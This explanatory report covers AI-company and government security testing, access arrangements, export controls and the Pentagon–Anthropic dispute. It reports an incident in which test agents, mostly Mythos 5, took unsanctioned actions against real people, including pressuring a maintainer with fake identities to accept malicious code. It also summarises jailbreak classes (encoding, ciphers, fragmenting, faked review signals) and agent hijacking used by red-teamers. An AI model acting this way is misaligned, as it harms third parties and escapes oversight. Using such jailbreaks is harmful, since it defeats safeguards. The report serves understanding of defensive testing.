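# How AI companies and national-security agencies cooperate on security testing, and what happens when governments restrict access to models

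## Who tests AI models, what access they get and what governments can do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, some of these companies have let government specialists in the United States and Britain test new models. The specialists check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent this. Testing before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing. It depends on agreements that either side may end, because no US federal or British law requires companies to provide models for testing.

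In 2026 the US government also began to restrict who could use particular models. Some officials depend on a company's goodwill for access to its models, while others in the same government, and in one case the same department, can now cut off that company's customers.

### Why companies and agencies need each other

AI companies have the models, the computing power to run them and the engineers who understand them, so an agency can't find out how well an unreleased model can hack without the company's help. Agencies have legal power, secret intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are attempting, and classified networks where people with security clearances can work with that intelligence.

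AI companies need government help to block dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, because their engineers must know which answers are dangerous and much of that information is secret. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the US stockpile, and reported that the filter worked well on real conversations in early use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Agencies also share some of what they know through public warnings. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warned with two other agencies that Chinese companies were distilling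 American frontier models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers.

Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise, resources and access. In the same proposal, OpenAI asks for a single national safety regime, which would be easier for a company to comply with than different rules in each state.

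The agencies also want to use the models they test, so an agency can be both a company's examiner and its customer. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A national security directive of June 2026 required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

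### The bodies that test and the bodies that restrict

Most American testing goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations,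 some of them on models not yet released to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI is small and exposed to political pressure. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government loan and puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, still far less than the British budget. In April the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the office still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this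 will soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others expect it to bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. Either way, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer.

Other agencies join the testing through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members at its founding in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members develop tests together and run joint exercises.

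The NSA also has its own centre, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which it founded as the AI Security Center. The centre works with industry to protect the AI in national security systems and at defence contractors. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agency a larger role on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of hacking ability.

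Before making that decision, the director must consult the head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the Commerce Secretary had also invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser to co-manage CAISI, the testing office.

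Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls, which are legal limits on who may receive a technology. They can bar foreign nationals inside the United States as well as buyers abroad. Answering to the same secretary as the bureau does not give CAISI a say over restrictions. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, although CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

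Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023. It says it tests models to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems. Its ties to the country's intelligence community are closer than CAISI's place in a standards laboratory might lead one to expect, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Britain also has no major AI developer of its own to turn to instead.

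### Red-teaming, classifiers and jailbreaks

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. In July 2025 CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

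Companies use several layers of protection against misuse of a model. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them, and add safeguard classifiers. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A nuclear classifier, for instance, should allow a student's question about how a reactor makes electricity and block a request for help designing a bomb. It can wrongly block the student or miss the bomb request, and a company that tightens it to catch more bomb requests will usually block more students too.

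A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these protections. For example, a user might find a wording that gets a model to explain how to make a certain poison after it has refused. The jailbreak is narrow if the wording works only for that question, and universal if it works for every forbidden question about chemical weapons. A universal jailbreak is far more serious because an attacker can reuse it at each step of a project instead of having to find a new one.

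### What "access" can mean

When officials say that an agency has access to a model, they may mean arrangements that differ widely in what a tester can learn and who can end the access.

Most outside evaluations have been done through the company's own service, with testers sending requests over an interface and reading the responses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Testers see how the product behaves with its safeguards on, much as a customer or an attacker would. When the model fails a task, however, they often can't tell whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard intervened. The company can close a tester's account at any time. A government can also force the company to cut off access, even for the government's own agencies. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during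 the export-control dispute.

To find out what a model is able to do, testers use versions with reduced safeguards. Developers often give CAISI models with some or all protections removed, including "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. Testers usually reach these versions through a company interface, so the company can withdraw them. Anthropic gave government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then refine it against stronger ones. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Such help makes testing faster, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a real attacker would have none of it.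 OpenAI noted that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to reach.

An agency may instead run a copy of the model on computers it controls. Its staff can then try the model on their own software and records without sending either to the company, and learn how it performs at the agency's real work. The agency controls whether the copy keeps running, and the company cannot easily recall it, though it can refuse to supply the next version.

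On classified networks, testers can measure a model against real weapons data or real military systems, which no unclassified test can include. Who can turn the model off depends on the contract and the technical design, and the two best-known arrangements differ. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in stressing this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military operations. OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates the safeguards, that its cleared staff stay involved, and that it could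 end the contract if the department broke the terms.

When testers get access matters as much as how much access they get. Ticong (2026) observed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a tester who receives a model after release can still find flaws, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch. None of these arrangements lets an evaluator examine the company itself, which requires something like an employee's access to staff, documents and internal systems. METR, an independent evaluation group rather than a government body, was the first to get such access. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

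### Three levers and a test for "voluntary"

The US government has used three methods to influence AI companies. It can use its buying power by cancelling contracts or declaring a company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of the company's products in defence work. It can use export controls to forbid a company to serve foreign users without a licence. Officials can also informally ask a company to delay or withhold a model, without issuing a legal order.

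The lack of a statute requiring cooperation is weak evidence that it is voluntary. It is better to ask whether the company can decline, what it would lose by declining, and what recourse it would have if the government penalized it for doing so. Cooperation can be more or less voluntary, and the degree can change even when the text of an agreement does not.

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A company can decline, and section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. That clause is narrower than the explicit prohibition Defense One took it to be, because section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have, including export control. The consequences of declining therefore depend on how officials use those powers. Section 5(c) creates no right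 enforceable against the government, so a company that suffered for declining would have to sue under some other law.

A company's ability to refuse a government depends on whether the government uses contract terms, an export control or an informal request. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms of use, but doing so cost it a $200 million contract, Newsday reported, and led to a supply-chain risk designation. It challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite early results. A company cannot lawfully refuse an export control once it takes effect, though it can seek a licence or negotiate. An informal request is legally the easiest of the three to refuse but perhaps the hardest to judge in practice, because the company must guess the consequences of refusing and has no written order to challenge in court.

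A company that is free to refuse one government may also be under pressure from another. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the UK had no legal power to require it. In the same month, reports appeared that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was over, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If those reports are right, Anthropic may have withheld the model because the US government asked it to.

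## Joint testing and safeguard research since 2024

### The agreements and their public terms

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what the two sides intend to do and usually create no legal duties. According to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the institute would get access to each company's new models before and after public release, to study their abilities and risks and ways to reduce those risks. NIST said at the time that the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

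The agreements survived a change of administration, though their future was unclear for a while. In July 2025, a month after the institute became CAISI, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety-evaluation agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to write measurement standards and let industry run the evaluations. But the Commerce Department indicated that CAISI would continue much of the same work, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published that month, recommended that CAISI help build national-security evaluations. In January 2026, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

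On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American frontier developers. Anthropic was providing unreleased models to CAISI while fighting a different government department in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

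Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's announcement. The agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research with the companies. They also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which describes a common practice rather than a requirement. Microsoft said its agreement covers testing its frontier models, assessing its safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI.

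Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long before a release a company should hand over its model, whether it must fix the problems testers find, who decides what becomes public, or what the 2026 renegotiation changed. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website by 11 May. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued its internal testing.

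### What 40 evaluations amount to

CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations as of May 2026. This count is the only published measure of how much testing the agreements have produced. If all the evaluations came after the first agreements, CAISI finished about two a month. Some covered models that companies had shared before release.

The count reveals little else. It combines tests before and after release, and an afternoon of automated questions could count as one evaluation, as could two months of expert attacks. CAISI hasn't said how many models or companies the count covers. It's also unclear whether the count includes Chinese models, which CAISI assesses too and can often obtain without an agreement. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, for instance, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it for anyone to download in June 2026.

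It would be more useful to know how many flaws CAISI found and how many of them the companies fixed. The public evidence favours UK AISI. Transformer looked at the system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The cards listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI, which has a smaller staff, may have found less. Or its findings may have stayed private. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, and the companies may have left out results the government didn't want publicised. CAISI does appear to have tested Fable 5's safeguards, even though the system cards list none of its findings.

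### From access to repair: the 2025 tests

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The accounts are much more detailed than anything the government has released about the agreements. NIST and UK AISI both directed readers to them, which suggests that the testers accept them as accurate, although the companies chose the examples.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It used early access to the product to learn how the system fitted together, and its team of cybersecurity and AI-agent specialists then attacked the released version. The team found two flaws in the product, which people were already using.

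At first the testers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in OpenAI's design would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help look for weaknesses. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

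A conventional security team might well have dismissed the two software flaws as harmless, and a team that knew only about language models might never have found them. This is good evidence that government testers can add something to a company's own work. The speed of the repair is less likely to be typical. Engineers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing some code once they understand it, whereas a classifier that misses disguised requests may need new training data, retraining and another round of attacks to test the change.

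UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was closer to that slower pattern. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but was not tied to either launch. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off individual protections on request so that the testers could attack one layer at a time. The testers' goal was to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built test configurations in response to the testers' findings.

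UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. One group of problems came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which allowed harmful material to enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed these problems.

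By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the full system, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that it would probably notice a real attacker and ban the account before the attack was ready. That is plausible, but the tests did not measure it directly because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. It remained unclear how soon a ban would come and whether an attacker could continue with new accounts.

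Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions before the release of models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued after deployment. Anthropic gave the testers descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, so that they could concentrate on likely weak points. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

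The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic concluded that the design was vulnerable to a whole class of such attacks, so it restructured the safeguards rather than just blocking that encoding. The table lists this and the other main findings from both companies' accounts.

| Tester and target | Kind of weakness | Company's response | Published repair time |
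|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Software flaws combined with agent hijacking | Fixed the flaws | One business day |
| UK AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems | Improved the monitors and measured them against the jailbreaks | None |
| UK AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Configuration gaps that let content avoid moderation | Changed the product's configuration | None |
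| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | False signs that a person had already reviewed the content | Patched the classifiers | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Requests disguised with ciphers or split into harmless-looking pieces | Improved detection and filtering | None |
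| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Automated refinement of a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 | None |

Only one of the seven entries gives a repair time, which was one day. Companies have a reason to publish their fastest repairs, so this figure is weak evidence of how long repairs usually take. Neither company said how many reports it rejected, how many weaknesses it left in place or whether it ever delayed a release because of a finding. The accounts show that voluntary testing has found serious flaws and that companies have fixed them, but not how often this happens.

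Both companies came to believe that a long collaboration finds more than a single evaluation before launch. Testers need time to learn a system, and they have to attack it again after a repair to check that the repair works. This is another reason to treat the count of 40 evaluations with caution, since a whole summer spent testing one company's safeguards might add only one to the total.

### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency built a classifier

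Anthropic could not test its nuclear safeguards alone. Testing them requires judging whether a model's answers about weapon design are correct and whether they would save a bomb-maker any work, and the people best able to judge this may be forbidden to explain their reasoning to the company.

Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then prepared a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, so the company's engineers could learn what to look for without learning all the secrets that made those signs worrying. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as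 they happen.

The two sides then had to find out whether the classifier worked. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it could not simply give NNSA real conversations and have weapons experts mark the classifier's mistakes, which would have been the natural test. NNSA could not share classified material for use as test questions.

They solved this with synthetic prompts, which let them test the classifier without having to share real users' conversations with the government or classified documents with Anthropic. NNSA provided some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

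Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so all of its errors were dangerous prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In real conversations the dangerous share is tiny, so the classifier mostly has to leave harmless ones alone.

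The test was too small to show how well the classifier avoids flagging harmless conversations. Anthropic didn't give an exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every hundred would have a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. In a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, that same classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the others. The true error rate may be far lower than one in a hundred, but a perfect score on even a few hundred harmless prompts can't establish that.

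The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second system to review and summarise several flagged conversations together, and with that context the second system correctly identified them as harmless. This suggests the classifier is more useful as a first filter than as an automatic block.

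There is also some evidence that the classifier catches dangerous requests outside the prepared test. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent deliberately worrying prompts during routine work, and it flagged them. That is better evidence than a test in which everyone knows what is being tested, but Anthropic gave no numbers, and it published no error rates for real traffic. Missed conversations are particularly hard to count because someone would have to find them without the classifier.

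The published test also doesn't show how well the classifier handles people who try to fool it. Government testers got past Anthropic's other classifiers with ciphers and fragmented text, and the company gave no separate result for nuclear prompts disguised in these ways. The 94.8% figure may therefore overstate how well the classifier would work against a determined attacker. The classifier is presumably also limited by being built from a list that NNSA could share, which would leave out any signs the agency considered too secret.

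Even so, the project solved a problem that neither side could have solved alone, and the method should also work for other subjects where an agency holds secrets and a company holds private data. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA.

### Limits of money, power and information

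The work of 2025 took a lot of skilled labour, and CAISI has little money to pay for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it on AI readiness. A minimal version that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million. CAISI has roughly $15 million for 2026, which is less than either amount. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview showed how quickly models' hacking ability was growing.

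IFP put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers or outside contracts. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Computing power is also limited. In its model, IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or nearly $6 million a year for a fully funded CAISI. At the same ratio, today's budget would provide about $1 million.

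A shortage of staff and computing can make a model look safer than it is. A model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do at its best. If they can try only a few, they may wrongly report that it can't do something. They also have to read long records of its reasoning, because a model may pass by guessing or fail because the question was faulty.

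AI agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the correct flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

CAISI's remit, as NIST describes it, also includes no power to demand a model or delay a release. Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing, so an administration can change its tasks without a new law. If CAISI found a dangerous weakness the day before a launch, it could warn the company and tell other officials, some of whom have legal powers over companies, but the company would decide whether to wait.

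CAISI and UK AISI also depend on companies for information. The best findings of 2025 came from testers who had unprotected models and internal documents and could see the classifiers' scores. A company that wanted an easier test could offer only the finished product for a few days, and the testers might then find nothing. The public would hear that the model had passed a government evaluation but would have no way to know how much the testers had been able to examine. UK AISI may also get access to new models later than US agencies, if reports are right that the White House asked for those agencies to test them first.

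Deep access creates its own risk because testers often have to remove the safeguards that would otherwise restrain a model. In July 2026, UK AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to put malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

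Anthropic found four other incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner had built. In those tests, Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

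## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In 2025, while government testers were attacking Anthropic's safeguards, the US military was using the company's Claude models. The Pentagon and Anthropic then got into a dispute over two uses that the company would not allow, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

### The contract and the two forbidden uses

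US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other contractors' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

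Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract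 for AI services.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people but can do little with them if analysts must read them one by one. A model could combine those records into a profile of each person, perhaps legally. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the two limits.

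### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threat to treat Claude as too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with the threat to compel its supply as essential to defence.

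Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

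The formal justification came later, in a four-page risk memo that Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, finished on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

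### What the designation does and whom it binds

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Congress passed the first law in 2010 because it feared suppliers could plant malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The Pentagon's instructions for applying that law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

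| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon used it for | Excluding Anthropic from contracts for national-security systems | Removing Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the department |
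| Latest ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026); Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Neither designation stops a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated customers. Under the 2018 law, the ban applies to contractors through contract clauses that forbid them to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the scope of this restriction is unclear in practice. A contractor plainly can't use Claude to write software for the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether the clause covers a personnel system that runs on Claude and also serves the staff on that contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

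Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his wider order against all business with Anthropic, but they refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

The use of these laws against Anthropic was contested because it is an American company that stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. The Pentagon could have declined those terms and bought from someone else, as it does with any supplier whose terms it dislikes.

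### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military gets its AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For the next few months, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government.

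Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the 2010 law, which covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards required by Congress and its own regulations. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his letters to the committees. The risk assessment came from Michael when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

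The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" in the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that training Claude to refuse some tasks changes how the product works, whatever Anthropic's intentions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so the two rulings do not conflict over what either statute means.

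The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. No one raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had put up with years of Anthropic's advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. He concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Lin also held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the designation, because the government had shown no urgency, while the D.C. Circuit thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough.

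The refused term is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a much weaker one for why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's unrelated business. Lin's account of the motive fits Hegseth's order better. It also fits Michael's friendly email of 4 March, sent two days after he described Anthropic as a hostile party.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review's analysis supports her concern about the ruling's reach. Under the majority's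 reading, the government could designate an ordinary software company because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or send out updates.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or by all the court's judges. According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. That argument is difficult to accept if the ruling applies to as many suppliers as the National Law Review thinks. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed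 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

### The Pentagon's case

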